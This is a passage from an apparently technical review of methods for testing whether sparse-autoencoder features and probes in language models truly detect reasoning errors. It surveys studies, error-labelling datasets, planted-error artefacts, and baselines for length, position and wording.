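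Templeton and colleagues distinguished a feature's response to bugs from its effect on the model's behaviour, and tested the effect by clamping the feature, which means holding it at a chosen value. With the feature at three times its normal maximum, the model read correct code and invented an error message. At minus five times the maximum, it read code containing a typo and predicted the output that the correct code would have given. When they added an extra prompt symbol at the end, the model rewrote the function without the typo, though they warned that this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt. These results are striking, but they come from a few prompts and from values far outside the feature's usual range. Templeton and colleagues also had not shown that the feature covers every kind of code error, and suspected that many other features represent other kinds, so a low value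 is poor evidence that a program is correct.

### Features chosen by their words

ReasonScore selects features for "reasoning" by looking at particular words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more frequent in the model's traces and seemed to indicate reasoning. They were after words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, and gave each feature $i$ the score

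$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average value in a window from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. Dividing by the sums turns each average into a share of all feature activity. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature is equally active around all ten words.

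A feature that accounts for 0.4% of all activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003 if it is equally active around all ten words. If it is active around only one of them, $H_i$ is zero and the score is −0.001. The formula therefore penalises features that respond to a single word, but not those that respond to hesitant wording in general, and it has no term for whether the reasoning is correct.

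About 200 features passed the cut-off. Galichin and colleagues read examples for each and kept 46 that seemed to show uncertainty, exploration or reflection. To describe the features, they steered each one up and down and had GPT-4o explain how the output changed. Some fell into a group called "self-correction, backtracking", which is the group most likely to be mistaken for error detectors. A model can write "wait" before checking a correct step, and it can make a mistake without hesitating. Ma, Liang and colleagues set off supposed reasoning features by inserting a few tokens, which directly challenges features chosen this way.

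The steering results are stronger evidence. Steering with the best feature raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%. Answers were slightly shorter on average, so extra length does not explain the gain. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain is from 16 right answers to 20. On the larger MATH-500 benchmark, the best result was 95.4%, compared with 93.2% without steering. Galichin and colleagues had already used MATH-500 to pick the most promising of the 46 features, so this smaller gain is circular in the same way as testing a label on the examples used to write it. Steering with eight of the 46 features noticeably lowered accuracy on that benchmark. Even a large gain without these problems would show only that the features affect problem-solving, not that they detect errors.

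### Directions and features for errors

Another LessWrong post, *Finding an Error-Detection Feature in DeepSeek R1*, studied errors directly. It took about 49,000 partial solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and paired each with a copy in which the last number was changed. It kept the roughly 21,000 pairs in which the change made the model much more likely to continue with a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Actually". The proposed error-detection direction is the difference between the two versions' average activations at layer 20.

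The paired design is a strength because both versions come from the same attempt at the same problem, so difficulty cannot explain the difference between them. The filter is a weakness because it removed more than half of the planted errors, those to which the model hardly reacted. The direction may therefore represent "about to object" rather than "something is wrong". However, the author reports that the feature rose on the wrong number itself, before any correction, and that its highest value in unedited solutions fell on a clear mistake that the model never corrected. The second observation is a single example. The author says that the post does not rigorously test how many errors the feature misses or how often it fires on correct text.

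Theodorus, Swaytha and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to investigate how SAE activations relate to errors in chains of thought, including logical inconsistencies, factual hallucinations and arithmetic mistakes. They presented the work, *Finding Sparse Autoencoder Representations of Errors in CoT Prompting*, at a workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference. The abstract describes it as an initial step and gives no results or controls, so the abstract does not support any particular label. It does separate the kinds of error, which a single "reasoning error" label would merge.

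### The step-level autoencoder

An ordinary SAE describes one token at a time, but reasoning errors usually belong to a whole step. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an autoencoder that compresses an entire step into one sparse list of features. The encoder takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step as input. The decoder reconstructs the current step from the sparse features, the problem and the earlier steps. Because the decoder already has the context, the features should hold only what the step adds.

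Yang and colleagues then trained classifiers on these features to predict whether the step was correct. They compared the results with a majority-class guess, which gives every step whichever answer is more common in the data. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Predictor | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH-500 (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class guess | 70.49 | 70.65 |
| Step-level features, Qwen version | 78.58 | 82.74 |
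| Step-level features, Llama version | 80.55 | 86.24 |
| Best token-level SAE | 74.38 | 86.88 |

On GSM8K, classifiers using the step-level features correctly label 8 to 10 more steps per hundred than a guess that ignores the step. This is a real improvement, but much less impressive than "about 80% accurate" sounds without the baseline. The gain is larger on MATH-500, but a token-level SAE did slightly better there than either step-level version. The MATH-500 correctness labels also came from GPT-4o-mini rather than a symbolic check, so the classifiers may partly have learned to predict that model's judgments rather than correctness.

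The same features predicted a step's length with a typical error of about two tokens, compared with 28 or more for always guessing the average. The correctness classifier could therefore be relying partly on length, and comparing it with a majority guess cannot rule this out. A classifier given only the step's length would be a more useful baseline, and one given the step's full text would be better still.

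Yang and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that language models are at least partly aware of whether a step is correct before they write it. The encoder reads the finished step, so the features may contain what anyone could work out from the text. The encoder is also a language model that Yang and colleagues trained further to compress steps, so it is doubtful that its features describe the original model.

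The classifier is a three-layer network that uses the whole list, and none of this gives an error label to an individual feature. To label individual features, Yang and colleagues extracted recurring text patterns and had Gemini 3 Pro write labels of three to six words. In the version they preferred, the patterns predicted where features fired on GSM8K with an F1 score of 79%. (F1 combines the share of predicted activations that were real and the share of real activations that were predicted.) The categories they report there include reasoning, calculation and resolution.

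The classifier may still be useful. When Yang and colleagues used it to weight votes among 16 sampled answers, the small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 16.6% to 19.4%, and the Qwen model's from 46.2% to 46.8%.

### Good scores from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores distinguish trained models from models that have learned nothing. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while a control version that received new random numbers as input for every occurrence of a word scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the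 trained ones.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes along information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a feature for "788" and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The average score did not reflect this difference, though it is the one that matters for an error label.

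*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead kept the trained language model and froze parts of the SAE at random values. These partly random SAEs performed comparably to fully trained ones, including on interpretability scores. Both results show that a high average score should be compared with a random baseline, though they don't show that any particular feature is meaningless.

A model with random weights is an especially useful control for an arithmetic-error feature because it has never learned to add. If the search used on the trained model also finds a feature in the random model that separates new false sums from new true ones, the two sets of text probably differ in some superficial way. The researcher should then fix the dataset before interpreting features in the trained model.

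### What per-feature scores miss

Kim and colleagues tested the automated procedure against human judgement. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting 16,384 features from the model Gemma-2-9B, inspecting a small number by hand and using a classifier to extend their judgements to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of the features were classed as "well explained". Most of the others were "noisy", meaning that the passages on which they fired had no common pattern.

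For comparison, Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by their scores alone. On a reference set of 233 features, this method classed 58% of the noisy ones as well explained. The cut-off was lenient, an average score of 0.35 when chance on each score is 0.5, so a stricter one might have done better. The experts' advantage was also smaller than the 58% suggests, mainly because the classifier extended their judgements badly. Each expert's complete sorting had an F1, averaged over all five categories, of between 0.37 and 0.41, compared with 0.36 for the scores alone. The three experts together reached 0.62. The reference labels were one author's judgement, made after consulting a language model, so all of these numbers are approximate.

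In one of their examples, a feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description was accurate, and an expert saw that the boundary between the two was arbitrary only after comparing them. A feature said to detect errors could have a similar gap. For example, it might fire on false sums except those ending in zero, because another feature fires on those instead. Someone who read only the passages on which the first feature fires would not find the gap.

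The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. One expert read the machine-written summaries before the passages and later changed three features from "needs revision" to "well explained", which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. The two experts who looked at the passages first made no such changes. Anyone checking a label like "arithmetic error" should probably write their own label before looking at it.

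### Which checks the studies reported

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features is more critical than any of these papers. It places SAE features as a class between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", the two lowest grades on its scale. It calls the evidence from top-activating examples circular and says that researchers rarely test whether features stay inactive on closely related text. The case study is unsigned and undated and has no new data or count of papers, so its grades deserve little weight as a measurement of the field. Its complaint about related text mostly holds for the error studies.

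In the table below, a text baseline is a predictor that uses only the visible text, and a causal test involves changing the feature and observing the output. "No" means that the check is not part of the study's evidence for its label.

| Study | Text baseline | Difficulty control | Discriminant test | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, code errors | No | No | Yes, typos in English prose, but no odd-looking code that works | Yes, clamping in both directions on a few prompts |
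| Theodorus and colleagues, chain-of-thought errors | None in abstract | None in abstract | None in abstract | None in abstract |
| Galichin and colleagues, reasoning features | No | No | No | Yes, steering on three benchmarks, though for problem-solving rather than error detection |
| Yang and colleagues, step correctness | Only a majority-class guess | No | No | Only for style and strategy, by swapping features, and not for correctness |
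| *Finding an Error-Detection Feature in DeepSeek R1* | No | Yes, both versions share a problem | No | Yes, replacing and clamping the direction |

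## Defining the error and building labelled examples

Discriminant tests and difficulty controls both need examples already labelled as errors or non-errors. The phrase "reasoning error" is too vague for labelling. It can mean a false calculation, an invalid inference, a true step that doesn't help solve the problem or a wrong final answer, and a trace can contain any one of these without the others.

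### Four meanings of "reasoning error"

Suppose a museum sold 327 tickets on Saturday and 471 on Sunday, and a model has to say whether it sold more than 700 over the weekend. The model writes:

| Step | Calculation | Inference | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 471 − 327 = 144, so Sunday was busier. | True | Valid | No |
| 2. 327 + 471 = 788. | False | None | Yes |
| 3. The total is over 700, so each day sold over 350. | None | Invalid | No |
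| 4. The total is over 700, so the answer is yes. | None | Valid | Yes |

The true total is 798, so "yes" is correct, and labelling traces by their final answers would count this one as correct. Checking only the arithmetic would flag step 2, while checking only the logic, with the stated total accepted, would flag step 3. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a shorter example, in which a model computes x = −5 instead of 5 but still answers correctly because the question asks only for |x|.

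Step 1 is useless, but it is probably best to count it as correct. The annotation manual for *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a benchmark of graded solutions to school problems, tells annotators not to mark a redundant step as an error. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, likewise treats a step's usefulness and validity as separate criteria. Useless steps make good negative examples, because a feature that fires on them may be tracking irrelevance rather than error.

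A true calculation can still be a mistake, as 7 × 14 = 98 was in the bracket problem. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) describes a problem that asks how much a woman earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model began with 16 × 3 = 48, which is irrelevant to the question, and reached $82 instead of $18, although every equation in its trace was true.

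Published datasets define errors differently. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) does not label a plausible claim false merely because its proof is missing. It also allows a model to try an approach and drop it, provided the attempt contains no false statements. The same detector can therefore score differently on the two datasets.

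Both datasets mark only the first error in a trace. If a model mistakenly writes 788 and then correctly adds 10 to it, the addition is correct but the result is wrong, so it is safest to leave steps after the first error out of both the correct and incorrect examples.

### Whose error it is

Each kind of error can occur in three places. A false sum, for example, might be in a pupil's homework that the model is reading, in a line it has just written, or in the digits it is about to write after an equals sign. Evidence that a detector works in one of these places does not show that it works in the others.

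Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, replaced an earlier result in chains of arithmetic with a wrong one and trained probes to detect the change. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Among the corrupted chains, however, the same probes performed near chance at predicting which ones would lead the model to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The planted errors lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so there were probably few such failures to predict. Still, these results provide no evidence that a probe that detects errors already in the text can also predict new ones.

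Activations can predict a wrong result before the reasoning contains an error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), activations from the first step alone predicted a wrong result with an AUROC of 0.787 (interval 0.634 to 0.840), nearly as well as the full trace did. If the first mistake in a trace comes at step five, a high score at step one cannot be detecting that mistake.

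The apparent source of the error also matters. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply. Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the two positions. If a researcher takes false sums from user messages and true ones from model replies, a feature for "the user is speaking" will separate them perfectly.

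### Labels from people and from model judges

People agree closely about errors in simple traces. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) used annotators without special expertise to check traces from tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. *MathDebugger* (2025) used trained annotators for school and competition mathematics, and Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. Yeadon and colleagues ran a small pilot on very hard physics questions.

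| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tyen and colleagues | Whether each step is correct | 0.98 to 1.00 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| *MathDebugger* | Correct or incorrect | At least 0.87 on simple items and 0.72 on challenging ones (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Zheng and colleagues | First wrong step, in solutions labelled as wrong | First three annotators agreed on 67% of solutions to school problems and 48% on the hardest set |
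| Yeadon and colleagues | Final answer; any error; exact first wrong step | 93%; 86%; 43% (pairs of annotators) |

Alpha and kappa correct for chance agreement, unlike the percentages, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The figures for Zheng and colleagues are also inflated, because the team added annotators, up to five, until three agreed, and discarded about 30% of all solutions, most of them for lack of agreement. The remaining examples are therefore clearer than the traces a detector will be used on.

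Researchers can trust labels for whole traces much more than labels for exact steps when the material is hard. In the physics pilot, agreement on the step rose from 43% to 64% when labels one step apart counted as matching. Labels for the type of error were even less reliable. Annotators put about three quarters of their judgements into two categories, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped that question.

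Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solutions because even mathematicians hesitated without them. But seeing an answer can bias judgements of the reasoning, at least when the judges are language models. Yeadon and colleagues showed seven models a flawed trace together with a "known correct" answer. When that answer was the trace's own wrong conclusion, the models flagged the trace 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer. When a sound trace came with a false answer, flagging rose by 58 points, and in most of the new cases the models blamed an intermediate step. People may be less susceptible than models, but it would be prudent to collect their judgements of the reasoning before revealing the answer.

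### Labels from a program

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks over judgements of plausibility wherever possible. Arithmetic is easy to check this way because a program can extract each equation and compute both sides. The program should make mistakes only on equations it fails to extract correctly.

Checking equations with a program misses wrong solutions in which every equation is true. Hegde checked solutions to school word problems by an older model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat. The model got 72% of the problems wrong, and every equation was true in 67.1% of its wrong solutions. Hegde also built a detector from such checks and some features of the text. It flagged 12% of the solutions that carried out a wrong plan correctly, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions. These proportions will differ for stronger models. Program labels are excellent for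 a feature called "false equation", but they would mislabel the trace about the ducks for a feature called "reasoning error".

### Planted errors and the marks they leave

A researcher who plants an error in correct reasoning knows where it is and what kind it is, and can make thousands of them with little effort. Each planted error has a matching correct version, and the researcher can later use these pairs for a causal test. But the edit may change something besides the correctness of the reasoning.

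Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found an artefact of this kind in studies that judge which steps of a finished solution matter by corrupting part of it and measuring how often the model then gives a wrong answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of solutions to school problems, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. But these solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia removed that line and left the reasoning intact, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which shows that the model had mostly been copying the answer from that line.

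Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. These are the same model's accuracies:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The effect almost disappeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. Garcia measured answers, not features, but the same flaw could ruin a set of labelled examples. If the planted errors make the last line contradict the working, a feature for mismatched numbers will look like an error detector. Building all four versions of each solution prevents this, because the answer line then can't be used to predict whether the reasoning is sound. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) adds a useful variant that replaces the correct answer with the same wrong number throughout the solution, so the numbers stay consistent.

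Repairing labelled examples can introduce new artifacts. Garcia at first replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, which caused one model to flip the sign of 58 of its 100 answers.

The labels can also depend on the editing method. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in seven ways and recorded whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Their first labels came from a rule that treated words like "wait" as signs of correction, but some of the planted text contained such words. A probe predicted these labels with 99.9% accuracy, partly by recognising the kind of edit. After a language model relabelled the doubtful cases, the same type of probe on the same activations reached 75.0%.

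Jia and Mu also found that a planted error often has no effect. On school mathematics, the model Gemma-2-9B reached the right answer despite the error in 94.5% of cases. The text in those examples contained an error even though the model was not going wrong.

More realistic edits may not solve the problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes that small models make in multiplication and wrote a program that could reproduce at least 95% of them exactly. They trained models to point out planted errors, then tested them on errors written by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. One model's recognition of multiplication errors fell from 83% on planted errors to 20% on the model-written ones. Another's fell from 94% to 8% on small Sudoku puzzles, but only from 100% to 78%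 on multiplication. The program produced the right kinds of error but put them in random places rather than where the model was prone to make them.

Having a model write flawed reasoning is not a reliable way to build labelled examples. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) tested 26,584 machine-written traces, each meant to explain a particular wrong answer. A judge gave 67.3% of them the top rating for realism, but only 42.9% led a second model to the intended wrong answer.

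Planted errors are still the best material for finding candidate features, since nothing else gives such close control over the comparison.

### The final answer as a stand-in

Final answers are the cheapest labels and the least faithful to the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found errors in many solutions that ended correctly, and the share rose steeply with difficulty:

| Problem set | Correct answers with an error in the reasoning |
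|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

A researcher who uses correct answers as error-free examples will therefore mislabel more than half of them on the hardest set. The answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

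A popular refinement uses final answers to label single steps. Researchers have a model finish the trace several times from a given step, as Subhnil and colleagues did, and count the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. In the museum example, nearly every continuation from 788 would end in "yes", so the false sum would be labelled correct. These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer. Subhnil and colleagues keep that property separate from the validity of the step, which is the right approach for studying both.

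Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared these automatic labels with human ones by training models to find the first wrong step. The model trained on 860,000 automatically labelled examples scored 40.1 on *ProcessBench*, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. They also tried keeping only the examples on which the automatic labels and a model judge agreed about the location of the error, which left about 40% of the data.

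*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed with four models that the mistakes in these labels are not random. On problems that are hard for a model, it may fail even from a correct partial solution, and the label then puts the error too early. A stronger model may correct an existing mistake as it continues the solution, so the label puts the error too late or misses it altogether. A feature that tracks difficulty can therefore agree with the labels even where they are wrong.

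### How much a general label must cover

A feature's label should be no broader than the errors it was tested on. In *MathDebugger*, 52% of 610 wrong answers had logic errors, 38% had computation errors and 10% had expression errors. Hegde attributed 47.5% of one set of failures to wrong plans and misread questions. A feature tested only on incorrect sums has not been tested on the most common errors in either set.

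No published standard fixes the minimum, but the following would be reasonable:

| Label | The test set should include |
|---|---|
| "False addition" | Sums with and without carrying, short and long numbers, a wrong digit in each position, results both too high and too low |
| "Arithmetic error" | The same variety for subtraction, multiplication and division, plus fractions, percentages and units, in equations and in prose |
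| "Reasoning error" | Wrong plans, misread questions and invalid deductions as well, with at least one subject that involves no numbers |

Results should be reported separately for each type of error. If 80% of the errors in a test set are false sums, a feature that detects every false sum and no other errors will detect 80% of errors overall. Each type also needs enough examples. If a feature detects 24 out of 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%.

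Leaving one error type out of training is better still. Goel and colleagues planted five types of error, including results off by one, wrong operators and wrong units. They trained probes on four types and tested them on the fifth, and the AUROC never fell below 0.91. This is good evidence that the probes learned something common to all five types. It does not justify calling that "reasoning error", because every problem came from one of twelve arithmetic templates. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that the digits, units and length of the planted values still correlate with the label.

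### Choosing features on one set and testing on another

Testing every feature in an SAE produces many false positives, even when the SAE is fairly small. If an SAE has 16,384 features and none responds to errors, about 164 will pass a threshold of p < 0.01 by chance.

On a fresh set of sums, only one or two of the 164 should pass the same threshold again. A researcher who retests all 164 should therefore use a stricter threshold, such as 0.01/164 (about 0.00006), while one who commits to a single feature beforehand can keep 0.01. The layer, the cut-off for "active" and the wording of the label should also be chosen during the selection stage, since each choice is a chance to fit the data.

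Related examples must stay on the same side of the split between selection and test sets. If 327 + 471 = 788 is in the selection set and 327 + 471 = 798 is in the test set, the test is not independent. Hegde kept every attempt at a question on the same side, after finding that an earlier version had not. Goel and colleagues repeated their analysis with whole problems held out, and the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. The same templates could still appear on both sides, so a stricter check would hold out whole templates.

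The two halves of a split share any artefact in the data, as do fresh passages from the same source. Jia and Mu kept examples from the same question together, but their first labels still misled them. The test set should therefore differ from the selection set in how the errors arose. To find an arithmetic-error feature, a researcher could search on planted errors, set the threshold on a second group of them, and then test once on false sums that the model wrote unprompted, labelled with a calculator.

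## Ruling out length, position and wording

A feature can pass a test on held-out solutions because the wrong ones are longer, because errors come late in a trace, or because wrong solutions contain more words like "wait". Three checks show how much of a result these properties could explain. The researcher first predicts the error labels from length, position and format alone, then from the words, and finally measures how much the feature adds to these predictions. The first two checks don't use the model's activations, so it makes sense to run them before looking for a feature.

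### Predicting the labels without the feature

A hypothetical dataset contains one equation from step 1 and one from step 20 of each of ten reasoning traces. Two of the step 1 equations and eight of the step 20 equations are false. A predictor that uses only the step number gives every step 20 equation the higher score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a false equation and a true one, it ranks 64 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and ties on 32, for an AUROC of 0.80. A feature with an AUROC of 0.80 on this data could therefore be tracking only the step number.

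A baseline for false equations should include at least the number of tokens so far, the step number, the number of digits and the format of the result. It should count only the tokens so far because a model may write several more lines to correct a mistake, in which case the error itself makes the full trace longer.

The usual baseline for wording is a TF-IDF classifier, which counts the words and short phrases in each text, gives less weight to those that appear in most texts, and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. It cannot do arithmetic, so any success it has at detecting errors comes from vocabulary.

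A feature that seems to detect failure may only be detecting a single word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audited GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 300 prompts, the SAE feature that best separated failures from successes had a Cohen's d of 2.93, which for bell-shaped distributions means an AUROC of about 0.98. The audit traced this result to the word for the object. Changing that word moved the model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points. The effect of "keys" was stable across five random seeds, but the top feature changed from seed to seed. The feature predicted failure on these prompts, but a feature for one word would presumably miss failures with any other cause.

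For the third check, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has a simple rule. It subtracts the accuracy of the strongest baseline from the probe's peak accuracy, and counts the probe as evidence of information inside the model only if something is left over. This is much better than no baseline, but subtraction can hide a contribution. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, activations alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline of question features and log-probabilities (how likely the model found the tokens it wrote) reached 0.681. The difference is only 0.002, yet adding the activations to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, because the two were partly right about different answers. It is therefore better to fit the baseline twice, with and without the feature, and compare the two on the same held-out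 problems:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{feature}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

Researchers need to choose the baseline carefully when the construct is a false equation, because anyone who can add can tell from the text alone that "327 + 471 = 788" is false. A baseline that could add would score 1, and even a perfect error feature would then have a gain of zero. To test validity, the baseline should contain the shallow cues that the researcher wants to rule out. Comparing the feature with a competent reader, such as another language model, is also useful, but it tests whether anyone who has the text needs the feature.

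Some error probes beat a shallow baseline. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a TF-IDF classifier that read only the first step of each solution scored 0.590, while the probe scored 0.787 on the same step. Right and wrong solutions did not differ significantly in length (p = 0.211) or in how many numbers they contained (p = 0.726). These results are decent evidence against a purely lexical explanation. However, with 200 problems the length test could easily have missed a moderate difference, and word counts make a weak baseline when most words appear in only a few solutions. The comparison also doesn't rule out that the probe detects the difficulty of the problem rather than errors in the reasoning.

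### The reward-informed autoencoder

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) applied such checks to their own SAE in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They used solutions from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which each attempt receives a numerical reward, here between −1 and 3. They treated 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions.

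Nagilla and colleagues measured how well the two classes separated with a silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own class with its distance to the other class. A score of 1 means tight, distant clusters, and 0 means the classes overlap. With all the features, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually separated the classes, compressed them with UMAP (a method that maps many dimensions to a few while keeping neighbours together), and got 0.79. They point out that the score rose because they selected the features and measured the separation on the same solutions.

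The text alone also separated the classes. A TF-IDF classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Other versions show where the information was:

| What the classifier could use | AUROC in cross-validation |
|---|---|
| Words, with digits removed | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| Words, with answer and structure cues removed | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Words, with both removed | 0.83 ± 0.02 |
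| Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer | 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. Classifying solutions only by whether they contain a box gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.69)/2 = 0.65. All of the good solutions closed their reasoning block, compared with 83% of the bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the SAE's separation of good from bad solutions largely reflects "solution completeness", meaning whether the model produced a finished, well-formed answer.

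The study's results more firmly support the broader conclusion that the wording predicts the reward. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.83 after the answer and structure cues were removed. The three structural cues did much worse, scoring 0.70 with a spread of 0.20, which reaches down to chance. The remaining words could reflect the problem's topic or difficulty as much as completeness. How much the SAE adds beyond the text is also unknown, because the study reports the SAE's separation as a silhouette score and the text's as an AUROC, and the two can't be directly compared.

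As a further control, Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. It did not separate the classes. The silhouette was 0.012 on all features and 0.02 on the 50 that differed most between the classes, and no single feature passed the selection threshold. They infer that the 0.79 came from fitting the SAE to this set. That is plausible, but the generic SAE's training data differed in two ways. It was not filtered by reward, and it did not consist of solutions of this kind. Training an SAE on unfiltered solutions would separate the effects of these two differences, which they leave to future work. A silhouette near zero also doesn't mean that the features contain no information, as even the generic SAE's total activation had an AUROC of 0.61.

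The study is small and doesn't repeat runs with different seeds, and Nagilla and colleagues call the results descriptive. Low reward is also only a rough proxy for bad reasoning. The study is still a good example of what to report, because without the baselines, the result of 0.79 would have looked as if it came from a newly discovered set of reasoning features.

### Adjusting for length

If length predicts the label, one remedy is to subtract the part of the feature's score that length explains. The researcher fits a straight line to the scores and works with what is left,

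$$r = s - (\hat{\alpha} + \hat{\beta} \log n)$$

where $s$ is the score, $n$ the number of tokens, and $\hat{\alpha}$ and $\hat{\beta}$ the fitted intercept and slope.

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, show how this adjustment can change results. They built a score for whether a model given a plain question behaves as it does when told to reason step by step. They tested it on single-step sums and factual questions, which need little reasoning and should score near zero. The score was large in five of eight such tests without the adjustment. After the adjustment, seven of the eight scores were not significantly above zero, while the scores on school word problems stayed clearly positive (1.87 and 1.41 for two versions of the model).

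Singh and colleagues warn that the adjustment may also remove variation that comes from reasoning. Similarly, if errors themselves made traces longer, the adjustment would remove some of the variation in an error feature that comes from those errors. It can also leave some of the effect of length in place, because it removes only a linear relation with log length. Comparing right and wrong solutions of nearly equal length avoids the second problem but discards solutions that have no match.

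### Controls for position

The simplest check on position is to score the detector separately in different parts of the trace. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) did this for probes that detect reasoning operations, such as breaking a problem into parts. Their AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.973 in each fifth of the trace, so the probes were not just separating early text from late text. For live monitoring, grouping steps by number is safer than grouping them by fraction of the trace, because the fraction depends on how much the model has yet to write.

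Grouping by position needs a fair number of errors in each group. An alternative is a control task, in which the researcher trains another probe of the same kind on deliberately altered labels that it can predict only by using the correlate in question. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two such controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied activations from a reasoning trace into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled each activation by whether this run gave the right answer. Early activations led to the right answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by inferring position.

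- The origin control gives every activation at the same token position one random label, which is fixed for that position. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising where in the trace an activation comes from.
- The within-position control shuffles the original labels among activations at the same position. In the example with the 20 equations, eight of the ten late equations would still count as false, but a random eight. A probe can then learn only that late equations are usually false.

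These are the average AUROCs over 25 tasks:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

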